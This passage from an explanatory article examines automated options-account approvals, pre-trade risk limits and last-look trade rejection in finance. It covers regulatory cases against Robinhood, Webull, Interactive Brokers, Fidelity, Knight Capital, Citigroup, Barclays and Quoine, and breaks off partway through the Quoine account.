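A rule for US brokers, much like the ones for insurers, requires a qualified supervisor to approve each customer before they can trade options. At Robinhood, whose customers trade through an app or website, software called internally "option account approval bots" handled most of these approvals. In June 2021 Robinhood agreed to a record penalty for this and several other failings from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

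### What an option can cost

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something, usually 100 shares, at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a stock trades at $48 and a customer pays $200 for the right to buy 100 shares at $50 within a month. If the price never passes $50, she loses only the $200.

The person who sold her the option can lose far more. If he doesn't own the shares and the price jumps to $90, he has to buy them for $9,000 and hand them over for $5,000, which costs him $3,800 after counting the $200 he received. The price could go even higher, so his possible loss has no limit. Brokers call this kind of sale uncovered writing. Spreads, which combine buying one option with selling another, fall between these two in risk. They usually cap the loss but are harder to understand.

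Brokers therefore approve customers for different levels of risk. According to the South Carolina Attorney General's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), Robinhood had two levels: Level 2, for the simpler contracts, and the higher Level 3.

### What the rule requires

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15* (2021) explains the steps brokers must follow under FINRA Rule 2360. The broker must try to find out the customer's knowledge, investment experience, age, finances and objectives, then decide whether options are appropriate for her, and which kinds. It must do this before accepting her first options order, even if she picks her own trades without the firm's advice. It must also keep a record of the decision.

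A branch manager or a principal (a supervisor with the right qualification) must approve customers to trade options. A branch manager who lacks the options qualification has ten business days to get a decision from someone who has it.

The broker must also send the customer her details to check within 15 days of approval, unless they are already in her account agreement. If she doesn't object, they count as verified. This will catch a typing error, but it is unlikely to catch a customer who has invented five years of experience, because she has no reason to correct it. Approval therefore depends heavily on what customers say about themselves, and those most eager to trade have a reason to exaggerate.

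### How the bots decided

Robinhood started offering options in December 2017. Bots made most of the decisions to approve customers for options trading, based on information the customers supplied about themselves. The firm's principals provided only limited oversight.

FINRA found that the bots had approved thousands of people they should have stopped or queried. Some did not meet Robinhood's own eligibility criteria, and others had accounts with warning signs that options might not suit them. The bots often relied on inconsistent or illogical information, such as claims by some customers under 21 that they had more than three years of experience trading options.

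That claim is close to impossible, because people generally can't open a brokerage account of their own until they are 18. But a broker may accept a customer who is 20, and may well want one with more than three years of experience, so a program that tests each answer against its own minimum will pass both. It will detect the contradiction only if it has been programmed to compare the two answers.

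FINRA faulted Robinhood for failing to exercise due diligence. It did not object to using software in itself, and this distinction became important when it turned to other brokers.

### Who received the money

Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest, without admitting or denying the charges. It was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered. The fine covered all the findings together, including system outages and unreported customer complaints, with no separate amount for the faulty approvals.

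Of the $12.6 million in restitution, more than $7 million went to customers who had lost money because of Robinhood's misstatements, and more than $5 million to customers hurt by the outages. That left little or nothing for people whom the bots had wrongly approved. Robinhood answered to its regulator for those approvals, but the settlement did not make it repay what those customers lost by trading options.

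There is a case for leaving these customers out, because they had asked to trade, some had given false answers to get approved, and it would be hard to work out which of their losses a proper review would have prevented. FINRA also runs a forum where customers can bring claims against brokers, but a customer who had exaggerated her experience would have the awkward task of arguing that Robinhood should not have believed her.

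FINRA dealt separately with false and misleading information that Robinhood had given millions of customers about their cash, their buying power and their use of margin, which is money borrowed from the broker. As part of this, it described a customer who took his own life in June 2020. He had turned margin off, and he left a note expressing confusion about how he could have used it to buy securities. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance. FINRA did not connect his death with the approval bots, and stricter approvals would not have corrected the balances Robinhood showed customers.

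### Refused customers who changed their answers

Webull, a competing online broker, had similar problems. In 2023, FINRA fined it $3 million for its options approvals between December 2019 and July 2021 and for mishandling customer complaints. Webull's software did not compare a new application with information the same customer had given earlier. It approved more than 2,500 people under 21 to trade spreads, although Webull's own criteria required three years of options experience to do so.

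Webull also approved 9,000 accounts whose owners had said they had no investment experience. The firm's criteria should have excluded these customers, but programming errors let them through. The usual defence that a broker can't detect every lie does not apply here, because these customers had told the truth.

Interactive Brokers, a large electronic broker, is the clearest example of how a customer could get round a refusal. According to FINRA (2025), a customer who did not meet the criteria saw an error message saying she was not eligible. At first the message also listed the criteria. She could then change her profile and reapply as often as she liked. The firm later stopped listing the criteria, but it sometimes still told customers which category they had failed, which suggested what to change.

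Interactive Brokers kept every version of each customer's profile and made the customer affirm that it was accurate, but it never compared one version with the next. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* doesn't name the firm but describes a case with the same fine and findings. It reports that the software approved hundreds of customers whose claimed options experience had grown by more than two years within twelve months. One man's claimed experience moved between one year and more than ten before he was approved.

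Customers at that firm who didn't claim enough years of experience could qualify by passing an options exam instead. The exam was a sensible use of automation because it is much harder to fake than a self-reported number. But customers could avoid it by overstating their experience.

Interactive Brokers kept no record of which customers its software had refused, or when, so neither the firm nor FINRA could easily count how many approved customers had first been turned down. The firm paid a $650,000 fine. According to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $650k fine on Interactive Brokers*, the failings lasted from November 2019 to December 2024, ending about three and a half years after the Robinhood settlement. If the record penalty in that settlement was meant to make other brokers check their own systems, it did not quickly have that effect at Interactive Brokers.

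### What FINRA now expects of automated approval

From August 2021 to August 2025, FINRA conducted a targeted examination of how brokers approve options accounts, which led to four formal enforcement actions. In an interim update, FINRA (2022) noted that some firms review every application by hand, some rely almost entirely on software and others combine the two. It did not rule out any of these approaches.

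The update consists mainly of questions for brokers to ask themselves. For example, does the system flag a 21-year-old with ten years of options experience, or a 20-year-old student with an income of $300,000? Does the firm compare a rejected application with the customer's next one? If software made the first decision, does a person review the second application, and does the customer have to wait before trying again? FINRA also asked whether firms test their automated systems and look for customers they approved by mistake.

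These are good questions, and most of them address things that went wrong at Robinhood, Webull or Interactive Brokers, but FINRA stated that they created no new requirements. A broker can choose not to impose a waiting period without breaking any rule, as long as its overall system is reasonably designed.

It is also unclear how much a principal must do personally. Under the 2021 notice, a manager or principal must perform the approval, but the 2022 update treats almost fully automated review as ordinary practice. Perhaps a principal can satisfy the rule by approving the software's criteria and supervising the results, but FINRA has not said so. Lowenstein Sandler's *FINRA Issues Update on Option Account Sweep* (2022), a law firm's summary, points out that FINRA has given no guidance on when each approach is suitable, and that an online broker may find it impractical to approve every customer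 by hand.

FINRA does not appear to have changed the approval requirements in Rule 2360 during 2025 or 2026, although it has loosened some related rules. FINRA (2026) announced in April that new margin standards would replace the $25,000 minimum for frequent day traders. In September the SEC approved a change that removes the need for a principal's approval when investment advisers divide bulk orders among their clients. According to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026), such approval has limited use in "today's automated environment". The same argument could be made about options accounts, but it would be weaker because an adviser dividing an order is a professional, while the approval of an options account is supposed to protect a member of the public who may not know what she is buying.

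### Whether a person would have done better

At Fidelity, one of the largest US brokers, software screened online applications and a principal then approved or refused them, but the results were much the same as at Robinhood. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* reports that Fidelity required one year of investment experience gained after a customer turned 18, so nobody under 19 could qualify. Until February 2021, the software still sent applicants under 19 on for approval in batches if they claimed a year of experience, and principals approved people who did not meet the criteria. FINRA fined Fidelity $900,000.

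The Massachusetts Securities Division's *In the Matter of Fidelity Brokerage Services LLC* (2023) explains why the reviewers helped so little. In this settlement, Fidelity paid the state another $750,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The company had about 51 reviewers in Kentucky, all of whom had passed the supervisors' examination. The table shows the minimum pace Fidelity expected of certain reviewers and how long 100,000 applications would take at each pace.

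| Type of application | Minimum per hour | Time for each | Time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic, faster target | 300 | 12 seconds | 333 hours |
| Electronic, slower target | 50 | 72 seconds | 2,000 hours |
| Paper | 12 | 5 minutes | 8,333 hours |

In twelve seconds, a reviewer can see that a box is empty but can hardly consider whether an applicant's income is plausible for her job and age. Reviewers could open a customer's earlier applications, but Fidelity's process did not require them to. A written policy told them to watch for people who kept reapplying with better figures, but Fidelity did not enforce it and deleted the instruction in the second half of 2021. The state's original complaint alleged that Fidelity refused one applicant when he gave his job as "Scientist" and approved him a day later when he gave it as "CEO".

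So a person reading the same answers at that speed would probably not have done much better than Robinhood's bots. A reviewer with five minutes and the customer's earlier applications very likely would have, but software could make much of the same improvement. A program can compare two applications instantly and consistently, and when Fidelity fixed its system, it added an automated age check and limited how often customers could apply. Neither a person nor a program can do much about a customer who tells the same plausible lie every time, unless someone phones the customer or requires them to take a test.

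People have a clearer advantage over software in catching mistakes that the programmers did not foresee. Webull's software repeated one such error across 9,000 accounts. A reviewer who read "no investment experience" on an approved application would have had good reason to stop, and would probably have reported a fault after seeing it several times.

A broker can find a fault like this without having someone read every application. Suppose, for illustration, that one approval in 50 is plainly wrong, and that a principal reads 100 approvals chosen at random. The chance that all 100 are sound is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so she has about an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. Reading them at five minutes each would take her a little over eight hours. Some of the customers approved in error would already have traded by then, but the broker could suspend their options trading and correct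 the software before it approved thousands more.

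## Orders sent in error: Knight Capital and Citigroup

A broker that has approved a customer must still check each order before it reaches the market. This pre-trade check can use a hard limit, which rejects the order, or a soft limit, which shows a warning that the trader may override.

Two costly mistakes got past these checks. In 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders without anyone reviewing them first. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company mistyped an order, received 711 warnings and went ahead.

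### Eight servers at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones. If a customer wanted 5,000 shares, the router might send ten orders of 500 to different exchanges. A counter tracked the shares bought so that the router would stop at 5,000.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to 2003, when Knight stopped using a part of its router called Power Peg but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked filled shares to an earlier point in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders after a customer's order was filled if anything switched it on.

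In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

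In about 45 minutes on 1 August, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake, and had sold another $3.15 billion in error. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

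Senior staff noticed an unusually large position building up when trading opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so they had to know them already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. A kill switch, which stops a system from trading and cancels its open orders, would have been much safer than repairing the router during trading.

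### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent such accidents. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers use their connection.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), these brokers must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Other controls must keep out unauthorised users, block orders that would break trading regulations and send the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

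Nearly all the pre-trade checks must be automatic. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker can rely on manual checks only when people handle an order by hand from start to finish. Their example is a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades in person. If an electronic system plays any part in carrying out the trade, the checks must be automatic, even if a person typed the order.

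Medicare's rule for refusals of care is the opposite because it requires human review. The difference makes sense because a trader can usually resend a wrongly rejected order within minutes, while a patient wrongly refused care may lose weeks of therapy. Also, no person could check 1,500 trades a second.

Under the rule, each broker chooses the size of its own limits, but it should be able to explain the choice and show that it keeps the figure under review. A broker must keep its financial checks under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't hand them to a customer. It may let another broker run some of the regulatory checks under a written contract, but it remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

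The table compares these requirements with what the SEC found at Knight.

| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed the firm's capital limit | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically |
| Reject orders at a mistaken price | A cap that did not apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Reject duplicate orders | No comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
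| Manage other risks of market access | No second check of new code in the router and no plan for responding to a fault |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Chief executive's certificate | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply |

The SEC accepted that the certificate's wording was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. A correctly worded certificate would not have stopped any of the orders. It is hard to see how he could have known about the fault when his subordinates' reviews had never covered it.

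Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router after about three and a half minutes. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, it would then have been about $35 million instead of $460 million.

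Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost Knight, so the firm had a strong financial reason to prevent such errors whatever the regulator did. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

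### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The firm's order system let traders enter a basket of shares either by dollar value or by number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

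The mistake was easy to make and unusually hard to see that morning. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the UK's financial regulators, a tool that the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable, as was the data feed that supplied the index price. Without a price, the order system used minus one, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed a value of minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

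The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected more, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended more after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
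| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, while the trader's review of the warnings stopped none of it before trading began.

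The damage was also limited because the trader had chosen a method that spread the sales over the rest of the day. By the time the order was cancelled, Citigroup had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached its trading algorithm.

### How 711 warnings failed

At 8:56 the order system showed the trader 711 warnings in one pop-up box. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader could override the soft limits without scrolling down to the rest. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, reports that 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits and the others soft ones. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken almost an hour.

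The warning about the size of the whole basket, which exceeded a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed was down, it showed only that the system couldn't find the value. The trader could only cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them.

The poor display doesn't fully explain the error, because a final confirmation box correctly showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The figure appeared in a table with the number of orders, and the trader clicked "OK". Perhaps the trader had already accepted the size after seeing the expected 58 million, and treated the last box as a formality.

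Earlier experience may have encouraged this. In a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk dismissed a pop-up and later said that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that the firm wasn't monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft limits. Traders who regularly see harmless warnings, and whose overrides nobody questions, learn to click through the warnings. This differs from automation bias, because the trader ignored warnings that were correct.

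The trader was also reviewing their own work. Someone who hadn't typed the order would have had no particular reason to expect 58 million, and might have questioned $196 billion. But a second person might also have missed the error, as did the Citigroup staff whose job was to watch for trouble.

The team that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave, so another desk was covering. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them. When share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked news services to find out why, but didn't at first connect the fall with their own firm. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

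The trader found the mistake almost by accident. At 9:07 the trader opened a different system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. It should have shown Citigroup holding a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

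The same trader missed the mistake at 8:56 and caught it 11 minutes later. The second display may have worked better because it showed one surprising number instead of hundreds of warnings, and because the trader had opened it to check something. Human review can catch large errors under those conditions, but here the trader caught the error only after the selling had started.

### The fines

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Each fine included a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

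The FCA based its fine partly on how long an important control had been missing. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the firm never introduced one in London. The FCA started from 15% of the £480.8 million in revenue that the relevant desks had earned since that date, or £72.1 million. It then cut this by 45%, partly because of Citigroup's repairs to its controls and its cooperation, and applied the discount.

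Both regulators held the firm responsible and treated the trader's error as only the immediate cause. This seems fair, since typing a number in the wrong box is an ordinary mistake, and Citigroup had designed the system that let the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once. Punishing the trader alone would not have added the missing limit, so another trader could have made the same error. The PRA also pointed out that it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

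### Which hard limits would have worked

At the time of the error, Citigroup had a hard limit of $4 billion on a basket in New York. The London basket was more than 100 times as large, so the same limit there would have cancelled all 349 orders, whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the error.

A limit on order size would have been almost useless at Knight, where the average trade was only about 100 shares. The router's mistake was sending too many orders. Knight needed a limit on the total, or a check that compared the router's orders with the customers'. If a customer asks for 5,000 shares and the router has already bought 5,000, any further order to buy is wrong, however small it is. Such a check could have stopped the error almost immediately, whereas a capital limit would have let it continue until the losses were significant.

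Citigroup had a similar fault to Knight's in May 2021, a year before the $444 billion basket. That January, its staff had switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled other controls, including the one that detected duplicate orders, and nobody noticed for four months. When a client placed an order in May, the system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did, because the disabled control produced no alerts. A firm therefore has to decide where to set its hard limits and regularly test that they still work.

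Hard limits also can't catch every serious error. A $4 billion limit on baskets would let through an order from a trader who meant to sell $58 million but typed $580 million, or even $3 billion. A $100 million limit would catch these mistakes but also stop genuine large trades. Soft limits are useful in this range, as long as traders see few enough warnings to take them seriously. Citigroup's system, for example, could have shown one line comparing the basket with the desk's normal trades and required a colleague's approval to continue.

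### When a hard limit stops a good order

The main argument against hard limits is that some very large orders are legitimate. A pension fund may need to sell billions of dollars of shares when it changes managers, and a bank that has taken on a client's risk may need to offset it quickly. If software blocks the offsetting trade, the bank remains exposed to price changes it had planned to avoid.

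In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from a competing bank. Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase and split it into two smaller orders, but only the first, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They didn't notice the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

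The client's order was genuine, and the limit led to a loss, but Citigroup's systems were mostly to blame. They didn't check the order against the exchange's known limit or show staff that the two rejected orders belonged together. The loss was small compared with the $48 million lost in 2022. One example can't show how often limits cause losses on genuine orders, and the cost of many short delays would never appear in a regulator's notice. Still, a firm can reduce this cost by planning large trades in advance and having someone available to raise a limit.

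Raising limits also creates risk. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing sharply, the firm raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but Citigroup didn't review it again until after the May 2022 accident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. Elsewhere in the firm, equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of their price quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, though only 31 of those changes raised the limit.

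FINRA's *Market Access* criticises US brokers for similar weaknesses. It lists firms that had no procedures for approving a change to a limit during the day, recording the reason and restoring the old limit afterwards. A limit that traders can raise themselves is in effect a soft limit.

### Enforcement since the Citigroup fines

A 2026 case shows that brokers still struggle with soft limits. TD Securities (USA) agreed to pay the Nasdaq Texas exchange $85,000 for breaking the Market Access Rule between November 2021 and April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. Most of the problems began at Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024. Until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' decisions to override soft limits. Citigroup's auditors had found much the same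 weakness in 2020.

FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a settlement with the same fine and findings, though it doesn't name the firm. One of the firm's limits compared an order with the stock's average daily volume across the whole market. The firm had set this limit at 500%, so an order for five times a normal day's trading would not have triggered it. It later reduced the limit to 30%.

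The firm's predecessor had settled with four regulatory bodies over the same problems in September 2023, and had told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so. Nasdaq Texas found that it had not fixed them. The new fines in this and a related case totaled $225,000. Neither account mentions a market accident like Knight's, which may explain the modest amount. But fines of this size may not give a broker much incentive to fix a fault when it has already promised to do so and failed.

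Practice may be better at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how the controls worked. The sample was small and excluded large banks like Citigroup, where an order may pass through several systems before it reaches the market. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested those systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them.

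## Accepting and rejecting trades by software: Barclays and Quoine

After an order passes every pre-trade check, someone must still accept the other side of the trade, which makes it binding. In fast markets, software also handles this acceptance. Barclays used software to reject currency trades that clients had requested at the bank's own prices. On Quoine, a cryptocurrency platform in Singapore, software committed two traders to a price about 250 times the market rate, and the platform then reversed the trades.

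### When a trade becomes binding

On an exchange, a waiting order is an offer that anyone can take. If one trader offers 100 shares at $50 and another trader's order matches it, the match commits both at once.

Currency dealers often show a client a price on a screen but keep a right called last look, which lets them reject her order after receiving it at that price. Her click commits her to the trade, but the dealer isn't committed until its software accepts the order.

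A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a change on a screen, while trading programs often read the market and send an order within milliseconds. Delaying each order by a minute so that someone could review it would hurt the client, because the dealer would accept the orders that had become profitable for the dealer and refuse the rest. People therefore have to do their work before the trade, by choosing the rule that the software applies, or afterwards, by checking what the rule did.

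### How Barclays filtered its clients' orders

In November 2015 Barclays agreed to pay $150 million to the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), the state's financial regulator, over its use of last look on BARX, its electronic currency platform. The regulator estimated that about 80% of the bank's currency trading volume went through BARX, according to Courthouse News.

The system had a legitimate purpose. Suppose the euro jumps from $1.1000 to $1.1005 in the wider market, and Barclays' screen takes a few milliseconds to catch up. A faster trading firm can buy €1 million from Barclays at the old price and sell it elsewhere for $500 more. Dealers call such orders "toxic flow". To guard against them, Barclays held each order for a set time before answering. The software rejected the order if the market price moved beyond a certain threshold during the hold, according to *NYDFS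 Cracks Down on Last Look*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

The software did not distinguish orders placed at a stale price from orders placed at a correct price that then moved in the client's favour. Barclays treated the second kind as toxic too once its loss passed a threshold it didn't disclose, according to the finance magazine CFO. The regulator found that many of the orders the bank rejected between 2009 and 2014 were not toxic, and concluded that Barclays had used last look as "a general filter" against trades it expected to lose money on.

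The bank could probably have separated the two groups by checking, once its data had caught up, what the market price had been when each order arrived. That price was already $1.1005 for the fast firm's order but still $1.1000 for the unlucky client's.

### A held order, step by step

In an invented example, a client asks to buy €1 million at $1.1000 per euro, or $1,100,000 in total. The bank holds her order for 100 milliseconds and rejects it if accepting would cost the bank more than $100. During the hold, the price rises to $1.1002. The euros now cost $1,100,200 in the market, so the bank would lose $200 by accepting, and its software rejects the order. She tries again and pays $200 more.

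If the price falls to $1.0998 instead, the software accepts the trade, and she pays $200 more than the euros are now worth. Either way, she pays $200 more than she would have at the better of the two prices, so the bank in effect has a free option on her order.

The table extends the example to 100 such clients, none of them faster than the bank. It leaves out the dealer's usual margin. The symmetric rule in the last column also rejects an order if the price has moved against the client by more than the threshold.

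| Price after the hold | Orders | Bank's result on each, if accepted | One-sided rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1002 | 20 | Loses $200 | Reject | Reject |
| $1.1000 | 60 | No gain or loss | Accept | Accept |
| $1.0998 | 20 | Gains $200 | Accept | Reject |

Without last look, the bank's gains and losses would cancel out. The one-sided rule leaves it with a gain of $4,000, and the 20 rejected clients pay a total of $4,000 more when they buy again. The symmetric rule brings the bank's gain back to zero. It still protects the bank from the fast firm, whose orders always arrive just before the price moves against the bank.

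Barclays revised its system in September and October 2014 and adopted a symmetric rule, according to London South East's *Barclays Pays USD150 Million Over Foreign Exchange Trading Probe*. The regulator did not object to last look itself.

### What the clients heard

Clients noticed the rejections and complained. Four years before the settlement, a managing director emailed that support staff should avoid mentioning last look, adding, "If you get enquiries just obfuscate and stonewall." About two years later, a support employee was still insisting that clients be told support could not "confirm or deny the existence of last look". Some clients were told that a technical problem had caused the rejections, according to Finextra's *Barclays fined $150m for electronic FX trading misconduct*.

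Staff withheld an explanation from the clients who asked for one, which was a plain failure of accountability. Withholding it also helped hide the rule effectively, because one rejected order looks much like a network fault and a client would have needed records of many orders to see the pattern. Her accepted orders would have been the most revealing. Under the one-sided rule in the table, the price moved clearly against the client in 20 of the 80 accepted orders and clearly in her favour in none.

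There was little doubt about who was responsible, since the software did what the bank had set it to do. The settlement required Barclays to pay the $150 million penalty and dismiss its global head of electronic trading in fixed income, currencies and commodities. The bank had also suspended the head of automated flow trading. BBC News' *Barclays pays extra $150m penalty for forex misconduct* reports that the penalty came on top of $2.4 billion in fines that May for manipulating the currency market.

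Clients also got some money back, but they had to sue for it. Barclays agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action over trades on BARX between June 2008 and April 2016, but denied the claims (Newswire.ca's *If you submitted a trade or trade instruction for an FX instrument*). The clients' lawyers received $8.75 million of that, according to Law360's *Axiom Investment Advisors, LLC by and through its Trustee, Gildor Management LLC*.

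The same lead plaintiff, an investment firm called Axiom, did less well in *Axiom Investment Advisors, LLC v. Deutsche Bank AG* (2017), where it brought contract and consumer-protection claims over similar delays. Cornerstone Research's *Axiom Investment Advisors LLC et al. v. Deutsche Bank AG* reports that the judge refused to let Axiom represent two proposed groups of clients, because it had not shown that the questions they shared outweighed their individual ones. (Deutsche Bank's lawyers had hired Cornerstone for the case.) This is a serious obstacle for clients who have each lost a few hundred dollars, since few would find it worthwhile to sue alone.

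### The defence of last look and the FX Global Code

Dealers' main argument for last look is that it lets them offer everyone better prices. A dealer that must honour every quote will lose money to faster firms and recover the loss by charging all its clients a wider margin. A pension fund that trades currencies once a month would then help cover losses from high-speed trading it takes no part in.

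The argument is sound only as a case for checking for stale prices, and the unlucky client's order in the example did not pose that risk. The argument also depends on dealers passing the savings on to clients, who can judge this only if they know how often the dealer rejects their orders and why. A dealer with a narrow margin who rejects many orders may be more expensive than one with a wide margin who accepts every order.

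The main standard is now the FX Global Code, a voluntary code of good practice launched in May 2017 by the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), a group of central banks and market participants. Its Principle 17 covers last look. *Previously on Jurassic FX we looked at ‘Prehedgeosaurus’*, a sardonic FXStreet commentary on the Code, says that dealers should disclose last look and use it only as a risk control, to check that an order is valid and its price is right. It adds that the principle mentions no time frame.

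The committee later revised the principle to deal with another abuse. A dealer holding a client's order to buy €100 million could use that private information to buy euros for itself, push up the price and then reject the client. Under the revised wording, during the last look window dealers should not use information from a client's trade request, according to LeapRate. Central Banking's *GFXC publishes final word on last look* reports that the committee made the text firmer by removing the word "likely". Some "cover and deal" arrangements, in which the dealer makes a matching trade in the market before filling the client's order, are exempt.

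The current version of the Code dates from December 2024 (GFXC, *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025)). It changed five principles, but not Principle 17 (Lambert, *Updated FX Global Code Published* (2025)). A dealer can therefore still use software to hold and reject orders, as long as it discloses this and keeps to the stated purpose. But disclosure helps only clients who can take their business elsewhere, and the Code is voluntary and provides no compensation.

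### Thirteen trades on Quoine

Quoine ran its trading platform and was also the main dealer on it. Its Quoter program read prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's own orders, which made up about 98% of the dealing that supplied the market with prices. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what happened when the Quoter stopped.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several important systems but forgot to update the Quoter to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it placed no new orders to trade ether against bitcoin. No alert went out, because someone had switched off the setting that produced such alerts. Over six days, traders used up the orders that remained.

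By the night of 19 April, so few orders were left that the platform miscalculated its customers' finances. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform calculated the cost of buying the ether back from the few remaining sellers and flagged that the two might be unable to repay. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, without contacting them.

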